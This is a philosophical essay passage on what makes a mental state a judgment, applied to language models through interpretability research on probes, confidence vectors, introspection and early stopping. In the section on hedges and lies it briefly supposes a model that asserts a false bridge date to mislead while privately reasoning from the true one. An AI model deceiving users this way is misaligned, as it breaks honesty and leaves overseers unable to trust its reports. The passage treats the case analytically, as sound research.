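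She lacks a premise that she can use anywhere. Wide cognitive scope is therefore the best candidate for an essential part of the role. A person who judges that the shop is closed is prepared to use this in answering any question it bears on, including questions unrelated to why she first thought of it. Tiredness, distraction or illness may prevent her from doing so, so the requirement has to allow for interference. With that allowance, the man at the locked door probably does judge that it is locked, provided that he tells his sister to fetch the key.

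Requiring scope also creates a problem for Munroe. If scope is the essential part of a judgment's role, certainty matters only to the extent that it helps determine scope, and the teacher's certainty about the price of the ball did not extend the scope of her supposition.

A state's effects may not be enough to make it a judgment either. Malmgren finds it very implausible that someone could believe something without any tendency to reconsider it in light of evidence, at least if nothing interferes. If that is right, a judgment must be responsive to evidence as well as have the right effects. This brings the role view closer to Shah and Velleman, who require a judgment to aim at the truth. Suppose someone is confident that the shop was closed, and would remain so even after seeing customers walk out with fresh bread. It is hard to describe that person as judging how things are. But the requirement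 has to be weak, because people often hold on to a view for a while after the evidence has turned against it.

### Is the disagreement only about words?

Smithies raises this worry himself. One of Schwitzgebel's in-between cases is Juliet, who sincerely argues that the races are equally intelligent but expects less of her black students. Schwitzgebel and Smithies agree about what she feels and does, and disagree only about whether to say she believes the races are equally intelligent. Smithies says she does, because she sincerely asserts it, knows it and has responded properly to the evidence.

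Smithies follows David Chalmers's advice to ask what we need a concept for before asking what falls under it. He wants the concept of belief to settle which standards apply to a person. If Juliet believes that the races are equally intelligent, we can criticise her for not treating her students accordingly. Schwitzgebel wants the concept to describe a person's whole pattern of reaction, and worries that crediting people like Juliet with that belief would flatter them. Both aims are reasonable, but one word may not serve both. Dub suspects that "belief" is a "mongrel concept", one that lumps together several different mental states.

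Porcher recommends describing the processes that produce delusions instead of asking whether delusions are beliefs. He would keep the word "belief" for settings such as therapy and the courts, where people cannot do without it. This is sensible advice for psychiatry, and much of it applies to Munroe. If we knew how sure the man at the door felt, what he told his sister and why he kept going back, we would learn nothing more about him by deciding whether he had judged that the door was locked.

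However, whether the effects of a judgment have a common cause is a factual question. If one signal controls whether a person stops looking for an answer, asserts a sentence and reasons from it, there is good reason to have a single word for thoughts that pass the threshold, and Munroe's model describes something real whatever philosophers call it. If each effect depends on its own signal, "judgment" is only a convenient name for cases in which the effects happen to occur together.

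An experiment on repeated statements could help to decide between these possibilities. Researchers could have people read several times that a sari is a skirt worn by Scots, then observe whether they pass the claim on to someone else, turn down a chance to look it up, and use it to infer which country a traveller in a sari comes from. On Munroe's single-threshold model, these three behaviours should tend to change together as people become more certain. If rereading the claim made people readier to pass it on but no readier to infer anything from it, they would have more than one threshold, and a theorist would have to specify which one a thought must pass to be a judgment.

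## What would the same test look for in a machine?

The ideal way to test whether one signal controls when a woman stops looking, what she asserts and what she infers would be to lower her certainty about a single sentence and change nothing else in her mind. Nobody can do that to a person, but researchers can come closer with a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, because they can inspect and alter the numbers it computes. Although Munroe's account is about people, the part about functional roles can be restated as a test for such a program.

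### Reading and changing internal states

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) briefly explain how language models work. A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a series of computations called layers. At each layer, the model adds information from earlier tokens to each token's vector and transforms the result. It uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every possible next token. After "New Orleans is in", for example, "Louisiana" should get a high probability and "banana" a low one. The model then adds a likely token to the text and repeats the process.

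The vectors at the layers in between are the model's internal states, and they exist only while the model is processing a text. Its weights, the numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, connects this difference with the distinction between judgments and standing beliefs. A network would encode a judgment in its temporary internal states and a standing belief in its weights.

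A probe is a separate program that researchers train to recover some fact from a model's internal state. It receives the vector that represents this state but not the text. Researchers might train a probe on the vectors for many true and false sentences, then test whether it can classify new ones correctly. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to inferring from a brain scan whether someone believes the claim she is thinking about.

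A probe can find information that the model does not use. To test whether the model uses it, researchers edit the vector, let the model continue, and compare the output. For example, after the word "People", a model should favour "are" over "is". If researchers edit the vector so that it represents a singular noun, a model that uses this information should favour "is".

### Carrying information and taking something to be true

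Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that people can learn from a language model even if it has no beliefs, just as they can learn from tracks in the snow which animals have passed. They grant, for the sake of argument, that the model's internal states represent the world, but a state can represent something without being a belief. A man who imagines being head chef at a French restaurant represents himself as one. If he isn't one, there is nothing wrong with his imagining, whereas a belief that he was one would be defective simply because it was false.

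Hofweber and colleagues argue that a model trained only to predict text has no states of this kind. Its internal states do their job if they help it to predict the text, and a false but simple picture of the world might do that job better than a true one. Further training can change what the states are for. If people rate a model's answers partly for truthfulness, and developers adjust its weights to earn better ratings, being true can become part of what its states are supposed to achieve. (Hofweber and colleagues recognise an obvious worry here, which is that raters reward what they believe to be true.)

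Herrmann and Levinstein warn against inferring how a system works from what it was trained to do. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, not for believing truths, yet humans track the truth in many areas. This is a good reply to the claim that a text predictor cannot track the truth. It is a weaker reply to Hofweber and colleagues, who can agree that a model tracks the truth and still deny that its states are defective when false. Someone who thinks that playing the right role is enough for belief can ignore the requirement that false states be defective, but Shah and Velleman could not, because they hold that a judgment has to aim at the truth.

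A system that aims at truth is also subject to coherence norms, rules about how beliefs should fit together. Suppose a model has a credence, or degree of belief, of 0.70 in "Paris is in France" and 0.60 in "Paris is not in France". Hofweber and colleagues measure accuracy by the Brier score, which adds up the squared distances between the credences and the truth, counting true as 1 and false as 0, so a lower score is better. If Paris is in France, the model scores 0.30² + 0.60² = 0.45, and if it isn't, the model scores 0.70² + 0.40² = 0.65. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1, would score 0.405 and 0.605. These are more accurate either way, so a system that aims at accuracy has a reason to be coherent.

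Coherence is a useful check on a measure of certainty, but it cannot be a requirement for every judgment, because human judgments often conflict. If a supposed measure of certainty is equally high for a sentence and its negation, it is probably measuring something else, such as how familiar the topic is.

### What a belief in a machine would have to be like

Herrmann and Levinstein look for what they call an internal representation of truth, a mechanism that tags sentences as true or false, or with some level of confidence, and helps to determine the output. They propose four standards for it, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

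| Standard | What it requires | Why it is not enough alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | The tags are mostly right on settled matters | "Widely believed" and "true" coincide on most settled matters |
| Coherence | A sentence and its negation get opposite tags, and paraphrases get the same one | "True according to most Westerners" is roughly coherent too |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the tags works for cities, numbers and other subjects | A probe might find some other property that is equally uniform |
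| Use | The model relies on the tags to produce its output | It is hard to say in advance what the right effect on the output would be |

Some early probes that seemed accurate failed when researchers added sentences containing "not", so accuracy alone is a weak standard. Use is the standard closest to Munroe's concerns, but also the hardest to check. A model trying to deceive people would need the truth as much as an honest one, but would produce very different text.

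A true-or-false tag also does not show how the model is using the sentence. Chalmers points out that a system might represent a proposition as a belief, a goal or a supposition, with very different results. This is Munroe's mental state identification problem again, but now the researcher has to solve it. A researcher who uses a probe to find "the ball costs ten cents" in a model's internal states has found a proposition, and perhaps a tag, but the model might be working out what would follow if the ball cost that much.

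### Four conditions

Munroe's threshold rule suggests a more specific test. A machine's internal state would function as a judgment if it met these conditions:

1. It has a content that researchers can identify, such as that the ball costs ten cents.
2. A separate variable grades it, so that the same content can have a high grade or a low one.
3. The grade decides whether the content ends the search for an answer, whether the machine asserts it, and whether the machine uses it as a premise.
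4. When researchers change the grade and hold the content fixed, those three effects change.

This test extends Munroe's model of human thought to machines. Munroe does not propose this extension, and no one seems to have published it.

As with people, the grade need not come from its own mechanism, but researchers need a way to measure it apart from the effects it is supposed to explain. Hofweber and colleagues propose asking a model whether p is the case, adding up the probabilities of all the ways of agreeing, and dividing by the total for agreeing and disagreeing. If the model gives agreement 0.60, disagreement 0.15 and other replies 0.25, its credence in p is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. This gives every proposition a number, but the number measures how readily the model would assert p. Researchers would therefore learn little from finding that a high value goes with asserting p. They would learn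 more if a high value also predicted when the model stopped searching.

As with human judgments, the premise in condition 3 has to be one that the machine can use outside a supposition.

### Two dates for one bridge

Suppose someone asks a model with a search tool when Tower Bridge in London opened and how old it will be in 2034. The bridge opened in 1894, but construction began in 1886, so both dates might well come up as the model processes the question. Researchers find two contents in its internal states. "It opened in 1894" has a grade of 0.82, "it opened in 1886" has a grade of 0.12, and the threshold is 0.70. (All the grades and thresholds are invented.)

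Only 1894 passes. The model runs no search, outputs "1894", and calculates that the bridge will be 140 years old. The other date has none of these effects, although a probe can read it just as clearly. The researchers then alter the grades and ask again:

| Grade of "1894" | Grade of "1886" | Search? | Date it asserts | Age it calculates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.82 | 0.12 | No | 1894 | 140 |
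| 0.55 | 0.12 | Yes | None yet | None yet |
| 0.12 | 0.82 | No | 1886 | 148 |

The model would pass if the results came out like this. After swapping the grades, the researchers should use the probe again to check that both dates are still there. Replacing "1894" with "1886" would also lead to an answer of 1886 and an age of 148, but that would change the content rather than the grade.

The effects might also change separately. If the model searched for the date after its grade fell to 0.55, but planned a 140th anniversary party without waiting for the result, the grade would control whether the model searched, but not whether it used the date as a premise. The model would then have more than one threshold, like the man who turned back to check his oven.

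A real model's threshold is unlikely to be perfectly sharp. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, whose experiment is the closest published relative of this test, let the probability of declining to answer fall smoothly as confidence rises. They take the threshold to be the point at which declining and answering are equally likely. For the bridge, if c is the grade of the best date, the rule might be:

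*P(search) = 1 / (1 + e^−(14 − 20c))*

This gives the model a probability of one half of running a search when the grade c is 0.70, about 8 per cent at 0.82 and about 95 per cent at 0.55. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the question many times, or ask many similar ones.

A harder problem is that lowering the grade has the same effect on behaviour as raising the threshold. The researchers subtracted 0.27 from the grade of "1894". But c − 0.27 exceeds 0.70 exactly when c exceeds 0.97, so a model with the original grade and a threshold of 0.97 would search just as often. The researchers can't tell from behaviour alone which of the two they changed, so they need a separate reading of the grade.

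Kumaran and colleagues used a statistical analysis to try to separate their intervention's effect on confidence from its effect on the rule for acting on confidence. However, they built the intervention vector by comparing cases where the model strongly favoured its best answer over declining to answer and cases where it favoured that answer only slightly. The vector could therefore carry some inclination to answer as well as confidence in the answer. Their test also covers only one of the three effects, since it concerns whether a model gives an answer and not whether it reasons from one.

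### When a model has to output something

A person who doesn't know when a bridge opened can stay silent, but a language model has to produce some next token, and its instructions often rule out "I don't know". In one part of Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, models had to choose one of four answers and reply with a single number. Every answer a model gives under such instructions looks like an assertion, however low the model's confidence. Guesses raise the same problem in Ackerman's experiments, but her participants could leave an answer blank.

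The conditions therefore apply only when the model has a real alternative, such as declining, searching or reasoning for longer. Even then, a model might output whichever candidate has the highest grade, without requiring that grade to reach a threshold. The bridge example can distinguish the two kinds of model. When the grades are 0.55 and 0.12, a model that picks the best candidate outputs "1894", while a model with a threshold of 0.70 runs a search.

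### Hedges, characters and lies

A model's own wording, such as "it was certainly 1894" or "I think it was 1894", is an unreliable measure of its grade because raters influence how it writes. Training can make a model hedge about everything, including dates that would pass any threshold, if raters prefer modest answers, or sound certain about everything if they prefer firm ones. Hofweber and colleagues leave such phrases out of their measure of credence. They suggest reading "I am quite sure that p" as two claims, p and a comment on the speaker's own state, which may or may not match that state. Whether the model ran a search is therefore better evidence of its grade than whether it wrote "I think".

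A model can also write in the voice of a character. If a user asks for a story in which a tour guide gets the date wrong, the model may write "Tower Bridge opened in 1886" without having judged that it did. Researchers can check for this by asking the model for the bridge's age outside the story. If it calculates the age from the correct date, 1894, it used the wrong date only within the fiction.

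The helpful assistant that users normally talk to is a harder case, because it is arguably a character too. The grade might then reflect how likely the assistant is to give a date rather than how likely the date is to be right. With a well-informed assistant, the two nearly always agree. Researchers would have to find questions where they differ, such as those on which the assistant tends to repeat a popular error, and see which one the search tool follows.

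Lying separates what a model asserts from the other effects of its judgment. A model that output "1886" to mislead someone, but planned its own work around 1894, would have judged that the bridge opened in 1894. Hofweber and colleagues accept that their measure fails for models that can lie, because it relies on what a model says when asked. The four conditions do somewhat better because they also cover searching and premises. But condition 3, like the role of a human judgment, has to allow for reasons to keep quiet or deceive.

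### Passing without feeling anything

The conditions require a gating signal but no feeling, and the signal might be unfelt in a person too. If a model passed, that would show that some internal variable plays the role Munroe gives to certainty, but not that being certain feels like anything to the model. Asking the model would not help much, because it has learned from a great deal of text in which people describe feeling sure. Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, measure internal states partly because a model's reports about itself often reflect patterns in language.

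Some very simple programs would come close to passing. A quiz program could store possible answers with scores, display the best one if its score exceeded 0.70, and otherwise look up the answer. Editing a score would change the program's behaviour. The program would fall short only because it cannot use its answers as premises, and a programmer could fix that by adding a little arithmetic that uses them. If that makes the test seem too easy, the natural remedy is to require wide cognitive scope, which the program would still lack because it could use its answers only in the sums its programmer wrote.

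Programmers might also build the conditions into a language model. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) turns Nelson and Narens's theory into step-by-step procedures that such a model could follow, including thresholds that its confidence must reach. Oh and Gobet do not test the design. A functionalist should not object to a threshold merely because someone put it there on purpose.

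Chalmers offers a way to describe such systems without deciding whether they have minds. He uses "generalized propositional attitudes" for states that play a similar role to beliefs and goals but need not be mental. Even a thermostat plausibly has a state that represents the temperature as 60 degrees and a goal of 70. A researcher could likewise say that a model has a generalized judgment about the bridge, and leave open whether it has judged anything in the ordinary sense.

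### A related indicator of consciousness

Researchers on machine consciousness have proposed something similar, called HOT-3. It is one of 14 indicators that Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and their colleagues drew from scientific theories of consciousness in 2023. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), they concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but that there were no obvious technical barriers to building one with the indicators. A later article, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems*, treats the indicators as evidence of how likely a system is to be conscious, not as proof either way.

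"HOT" stands for higher-order theories, on which a mental state is conscious only if the mind in some way monitors or represents it. On one of these theories, a perception becomes conscious when monitoring marks it as reliable rather than as noise or imagination. HOT-3 concerns how a machine uses this marking and, as Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues explain, has two components. The machine must be an agent whose actions depend on a general system for forming beliefs and choosing what to do, and it must be strongly disposed to update those beliefs according to the results of its monitoring.

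HOT-3 closely resembles Munroe's model, since in both cases monitoring affects what the system relies on. But HOT-3 requires a whole agent, while the four conditions concern one state at a time. The improved quiz program might satisfy the four conditions in a narrow way without having anything like a general system of beliefs. An agent might also satisfy HOT-3 but fail the test, if it kept adjusting its degrees of belief in response to its monitoring and weighed them all in every decision, with no threshold at which a thought became a judgment.

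The two also use "belief" differently. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, who say they are not evaluating consciousness, count the representations that emerge when a model processes a text as beliefs. If a prompt claims that the capital of France is New York, "Paris" and "New York" may both emerge, and they would count as competing beliefs. In Munroe's terms, they are only candidates until one passes the threshold. The researchers measure a belief's strength by how often they can decode it from the model's internal states, which is not obviously the same as certainty. "New York" might show up often because the model is rejecting it. They average over the model's whole reasoning partly to reduce this problem. Their measure could still serve as the grade in the four conditions, provided that raising it for "New York" also made the model stop checking and start reasoning from the claim.

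## What have experiments on language models found?

No experiment seems to have tested all four conditions on one model, but researchers have tested parts of them. The best evidence is about when a model declines to answer a question, and there is almost none about what it infers from its answers.

### Finding the content

Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues tested Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3, two models whose internal states researchers can inspect. They asked the models questions with known answers, such as what the capital of France is, and usually included a false answer in the prompt. The models reasoned in writing before giving their final answers.

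The researchers tested whether an internal state contained "New York" by copying the state into a separate run of the same model, in place of the last word of the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model went on to write about New York, they counted New York as present. An answer's *belief dominance* is the share of the tested states in which it was present. For example, if Paris was present in 60 of 100 states and New York in 20, their belief dominance would be 0.60 and 0.20, a difference of 0.40 in favour of Paris.

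These are the median differences they found. The number is positive when the true answer was dominant and negative when the false answer was.

| What the prompt said about the false answer | Gemma | Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Mentioned it neutrally, as in "New York is a city" | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Credited it to an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| Credited it to a reliable source, such as an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |

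Mentioning the false answer neutrally had a modest effect, and presenting it as true had a much larger one. The measure therefore depends on more than which words are in the prompt.

However, it detects only a name, and the first condition requires a whole claim, such as "the capital of France is New York". So "New York" can score highly even while the model is rejecting it.

### Finding a grade

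Kumaran and colleagues had models answer 1,000 factual questions with four options each, and measured the models' confidence in two ways. The first measure was the probability the model gave to its chosen option, rescaled to match how often such answers were right. For the second, they showed the model its answer in a separate run and had it rate its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

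The first measure, based on the model's probabilities, is hard to separate from the answer because those probabilities also determine which option the model outputs. The ratings in words are more independent of the answer. The two measures were only loosely correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4.

The researchers also trained probes on Gemma 3's internal state just before it answered. The probes accounted for 58 per cent of the variation in the first measure and 39 per cent in the second, and each measure contained information that the other lacked. Probes on the state at the end of the question, before the model had processed the options, accounted for almost none of the variation in either measure. So Gemma seems to form some estimate as it processes the options, and each measure captures part of it.

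That estimate was a poor guide to whether Gemma's answers were right. When one right answer and one wrong answer were picked at random, the right one had the higher probability-based confidence only 62 per cent of the time, where chance is 50. For GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, the figure was 90 per cent. A misleading grade can still satisfy the second condition, just as a person who feels sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia has made a judgment.

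### Can a model report its own states?

Munroe thinks certainty comes from monitoring, so it matters whether a model can monitor anything about itself. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, adapted neurofeedback, in which a person watches a live display of a signal from her brain and learns to change it. They gave models sentences about moral and immoral behaviour, each labelled 0 or 1. Each sentence produced an internal state in the model, and the label depended on where that state lay along a direction the researchers had chosen. After reading some labelled examples, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence.

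Llama 3.1 got better at reporting its internal states along a chosen direction when it was given more examples. It did best when the direction separated moral sentences from immoral ones, and less well when the direction had no clear meaning. It always did worse than an ideal observer of its internal states. Ji-An and colleagues concluded that models can monitor only a small part of their internal states.

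Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues used the same method with belief dominance. They showed each model 30 questions, labelled by whether an answer's dominance was low, medium or high, and had it predict the label for new questions. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. On factual questions, Gemma was right 42 to 48 per cent of the time and Llama 46 to 54 per cent. On a second task, working out what a pronoun referred to, Gemma did slightly worse and Llama barely beat chance.

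A label that researchers derive from a model's internal state may also be predictable from the text. If the sentences labelled 1 mostly describe kind acts, a model can label a new kind act correctly without any access to its own states. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) tested this by shuffling the moral labels before using them to choose a direction in the model's internal states. The labels derived from this direction still depended on those states, but they no longer matched the meaning of the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.

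The probes for belief dominance were trained only on the vectors for two names from each question, such as "France" and "Rome". These vectors were taken before the model had processed the names in context, so they contained no information about what the prompt claimed.

| Dominance to predict | Model's own accuracy | Accuracy of a probe that saw two names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True answer, Llama | 46% | 50% |
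| False answer, Llama | 54% | 55% |
| True answer, Gemma | 48% | 57% |
| False answer, Gemma | 42% | 50% |

The comparison shows that the names alone contain enough information for this level of success, although the probes could learn from several hundred examples and the models had only 30. Singh and colleagues suggest that this information may be as simple as how common a name is. The predictions are therefore no evidence that the models have access to their own states.

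Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues also injected a vector for the false answer while Gemma was making its predictions. On factual questions, Gemma then predicted "high" dominance for the false answer 47 per cent of the time, up from 17 per cent, and for the true answer 23 per cent of the time, down from 35 per cent. The names alone cannot explain these changes, because the text stayed the same.

Singh and colleagues reply that Gemma may compute its prediction from the names, in which case the injection only disturbs that computation. This seems right. The experiment shows that Gemma's report depends on its internal state, but so does everything a model outputs, and a report can depend on a state without being about it. For example, a blow to the head can change what someone says about the weather even though she isn't talking about the blow.

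Similar doubts apply to a 2025 experiment by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, in which Claude models sometimes detected that he had added a concept to their internal states. Singh and colleagues could not test those models, but they found similar results with Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3. They then added trials in which they left the internal states alone and put an odd instruction in the prompt, such as one saying the model was obsessed with some topic. In these trials, both models often reported that a concept had been added to their internal states. Even when they could choose "the prompt was manipulated" as an answer, they did not reliably tell the two kinds of interference apart, so they may have been detecting only that something was unusual.

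Ji-An and colleagues also reported that models could *control* their internal states, for example by shifting them towards the moral end when asked to imitate the sentences with that label. A model could do this just by writing about a kind act. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026) removed that possibility in *In-Context Neurofeedback* by making the model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, they gave it a score based on its internal state. They told it to make the score as high as possible but didn't explain what the score measured.

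Across four models, three kinds of sentence and several layers, 45 of 120 comparisons showed a statistically significant effect in the right direction, and all the effects were small. On sentences that were true or false, where the score depended on whether the internal state resembled the state for a true or a false statement, only 8 of 40 comparisons were significant. This task is a little like being offered a million dollars to believe that you are ten feet tall, except that the models did not know what the score depended on. Their failure is therefore little evidence about whether they could believe at will.

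These controls undermine the claim that current models can observe their own states, but the four conditions do not require that ability. A person's brain gives less weight to sight in the dark even if she forms no view about her eyes, and a model could likewise use a grade that it cannot report.

### Declining to answer

To test whether models use their confidence, Kumaran and colleagues asked them the same 1,000 questions again with a fifth option, to decline. GPT-4o declined 56.6 per cent of the time. When it did answer, it was right 69.1 per cent of the time, compared with 63.7 per cent when it had to answer everything.

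The researchers used confidence from the first round, when declining was impossible, to predict what GPT-4o would do in the second. Its effect was about ten times as large as that of the question's difficulty, its topic and wording, or how easily a search could find relevant information. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77 per cent. Leaving aside a small adjustment for difficulty, the fitted rule is roughly this, where *c* is confidence in per cent:

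*P(decline) = 1 / (1 + e^((c − 77)/20))*

At a confidence of 57 per cent, GPT-4o would decline about 73 per cent of the time, and at 97 per cent it would still decline about 27 per cent. The rule invented for the Tower Bridge example was four times as steep. So GPT-4o has something like an acceptance threshold, but a very gradual one, and confidence alone fitted its choices only modestly well. Such a gradual rule does not clearly separate the answers the model has judged to be right from those it has merely entertained.

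The confidence that models expressed in words also helped to predict when they declined to answer, even after the researchers controlled for the probability-based measure. This held for all four models they analysed, although the verbal ratings were worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. A single grade of confidence may therefore not be enough to explain even this effect.

The result is harder to interpret because the researchers told the models that it was "better to be safe than sorry" and, falsely, that some questions might have no correct answer. A model might have declined because it was uncertain, or because it had been told that the right answer might be missing. Llama 3.1 declined only 4 per cent of the time under the same instructions, too rarely for the researchers to include it in their analysis.

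In another part of the experiment, Kumaran and colleagues changed the threshold. They told models to answer only if their confidence was above a stated level, which ranged from 0 to 100 per cent. GPT-4o declined more often as the level rose, and its confidence from the first round still predicted its choices. Its threshold did not match the instruction, though. If *T* is the stated level at which it was equally likely to answer or decline, the fitted rule is approximately:

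*T = 1.80c − 97.6*

At a measured confidence of 80 per cent, *T* is about 46, so GPT-4o would decline half of such questions even if told to answer whenever its confidence was above 46 per cent. GPT-4o may be very cautious, or the rescaled probabilities may not be the quantity it compares with the level in the instruction. With the original wording, Gemma hardly ever declined until the stated level was very high. The researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that worked best.

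Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a different mechanism for declining to answer in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, the model tends to say that it cannot answer. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates features for known names, which suppress this default. Features are recurring patterns in a model's internal states that correspond to something recognisable. In experiments on Gemma 2, a much smaller model, altering features of this kind made the model refuse questions about things it knew and invent details about things it didn't.

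This is good evidence that the model uses an internal signal to gate its answers. But the signal concerns the name in the question, not the answer. It resembles the feeling of knowing that makes a quiz contestant press the buzzer before she has recalled the answer. A model may recognise a name and suppress its default refusal even when it has no relevant fact, which is one way it can come to make something up. Munroe's rule requires a signal that evaluates the answer once the model has one.

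Kumaran and colleagues' trials ended too early to test whether confidence also controls what a model uses as a premise. To test this, researchers would have to let the model continue and see whether it reasons from an answer it would have declined to give.

### Stopping a model from the outside

Reasoning models write out long workings before they answer, and often continue after reaching the right answer. To save time and money, engineers have developed programs that stop them early. Many of these programs closely resemble Munroe's rule. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes one design in which a probe reads the model's internal state and estimates the chance that its current answer is right. The program then compares that estimate with a preset threshold to decide whether to end the reasoning.

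Other programs use the model's output. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes one that tracks entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the possible answers. Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 1 bit, and a split of 95 to 5 has about 0.29. The program stopped the model's reasoning when entropy fell below a set level. On a set of school mathematics problems, this shortened the reasoning by 15 to 30 per cent and kept accuracy within about 0.4 percentage points of that achieved with the full reasoning.

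In these cases, though, the program, rather than the model, makes the comparison. Suppose a teacher watches a student during an exam and takes the paper away as soon as the student looks confident. The student's confidence ends her work on the problem only because the teacher acts on it.

*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example of a signal that seems to go unused. A probe predicted with high accuracy whether a model's answer was correct, sometimes before the model finished writing it. Using the probe to decide when to stop shortened the reasoning by 24 per cent with no loss of accuracy. The researchers concluded that the models encode whether they are right but do not use this information.

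This counts against the third condition, at least for ending a search. If that signal controlled when the models stopped, they would already stop at about the point the probe indicated. However, Munroe's rule depends on certainty, and the probe was meant to detect correctness. A model might also have a very high threshold for stopping, perhaps because its training rewarded checking. Researchers could test whether the signal controls stopping by raising it inside a model and seeing whether the model stops sooner on its own.

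*When Is Thinking Enough?* (2026) points out that the probabilities a model gives its words are a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. The paper's method has the model assess whether its reasoning so far is sufficient. This is closer to self-monitoring, but the stopping procedure still has to prompt the assessment and act on the result.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues compared many of these methods on five models in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). They also interrupted the models at random points and generated eight answers from each point, to see whether a model that could already answer correctly would continue to do so. Sometimes it did not, and the drop in correct answers was larger than they would expect from random word choice. So an answer that researchers extract partway through may be one the model would later have abandoned, and it should not count as a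 judgment just because it is right.

Forcing a model to stop reasoning does not always work. The usual method is to insert the marker that separates the reasoning from the answer. Nguyen and colleagues found that models sometimes kept calculating and checking in the space meant for the answer. In those cases, the marker did not end inquiry, as a judgment is supposed to do.

### Raising and lowering the grade

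The fourth condition requires researchers to change the grade while keeping the content the same. Kumaran and colleagues came closest to this with Gemma 3. They made their confidence vector by subtracting the average internal state on 25 low-confidence questions from the average on 25 high-confidence ones. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the vector could not just reflect the difference between being right and wrong. They then added the vector to Gemma's internal state, or subtracted it, while the model processed 500 other questions. At full strength, the vector was only about 6 per cent of the size of that state.

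Gemma declined 28.2 per cent of the questions without any intervention, 66.5 per cent with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0 per cent with the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2 per cent in the low-confidence condition and 53.7 per cent in the high-confidence one. The push towards high confidence made Gemma answer more questions without giving it any new information, which is what Munroe would expect if someone could raise a person's certainty without giving her new evidence.

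Kumaran and colleagues estimate that about 67 per cent of the effect came from a shift in confidence and 26 per cent from a change in the rule that links confidence to declining. The first figure is less informative than it looks, because they measured the shift partly by the probability of option 5, which was declining. Gemma output whichever option had the highest probability, so moving probability from option 5 to the others is almost the same as making Gemma decline less often. A stronger test would add the vector when declining is unavailable, and check whether Gemma rates its answer more highly in words, runs fewer searches, and reasons from the answer more readily.

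Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues intervened on belief dominance instead. While a model was reasoning, they repeatedly added a vector containing the answer it would otherwise have rejected. On factual questions, this moved Gemma towards the false answer in 85.4 per cent of cases and towards the true one in 66.7 per cent. For Llama the figures were 75.5 and 83.3 per cent, and chance would be 50 per cent. They counted a success whenever the gap between the two answers' scores moved in the intended direction, even if the model's final answer stayed the same.

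The criticisms by Singh and colleagues do not affect this result, because it does not depend on what a model reports about itself. But the intervention may have changed the content. Adding more of "New York" to a model's internal states could make the model surer that New York is the capital, or just make it more likely to write "New York". Nobody seems to have changed the grade in a real model and then checked, as in the Tower Bridge example, that both answers were still there.

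### The evidence for each condition

| Condition | Best evidence | Weakest point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. An identifiable content | Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues could detect competing answers in the internal states of Llama and Gemma | The method finds a name, not a claim, and cannot tell accepting from rejecting |
| 2. A separate grade | Kumaran and colleagues could read two partly independent measures of confidence from Gemma's state just before it answered | One measure comes from the same probabilities that select the answer |
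| 3a. The grade decides whether the model answers | Confidence from an earlier round predicted when four models declined | The threshold is very gradual, and the instructions encouraged declining |
| 3b. The grade ends the search | Programs can use internal signals to stop a model early with little or no loss of accuracy | The program does the stopping, and Zhang and colleagues found that the models left the signal unused |
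| 3c. The grade decides what serves as a premise | No direct evidence | The experiments on declining ended as soon as the model answered |
| 4. Changing the grade changes the effects | Adding or subtracting a confidence vector moved Gemma's rate of declining between 7.0 and 66.5 per cent | The vector may carry an inclination to answer, and the experiment measured only one of the three effects |
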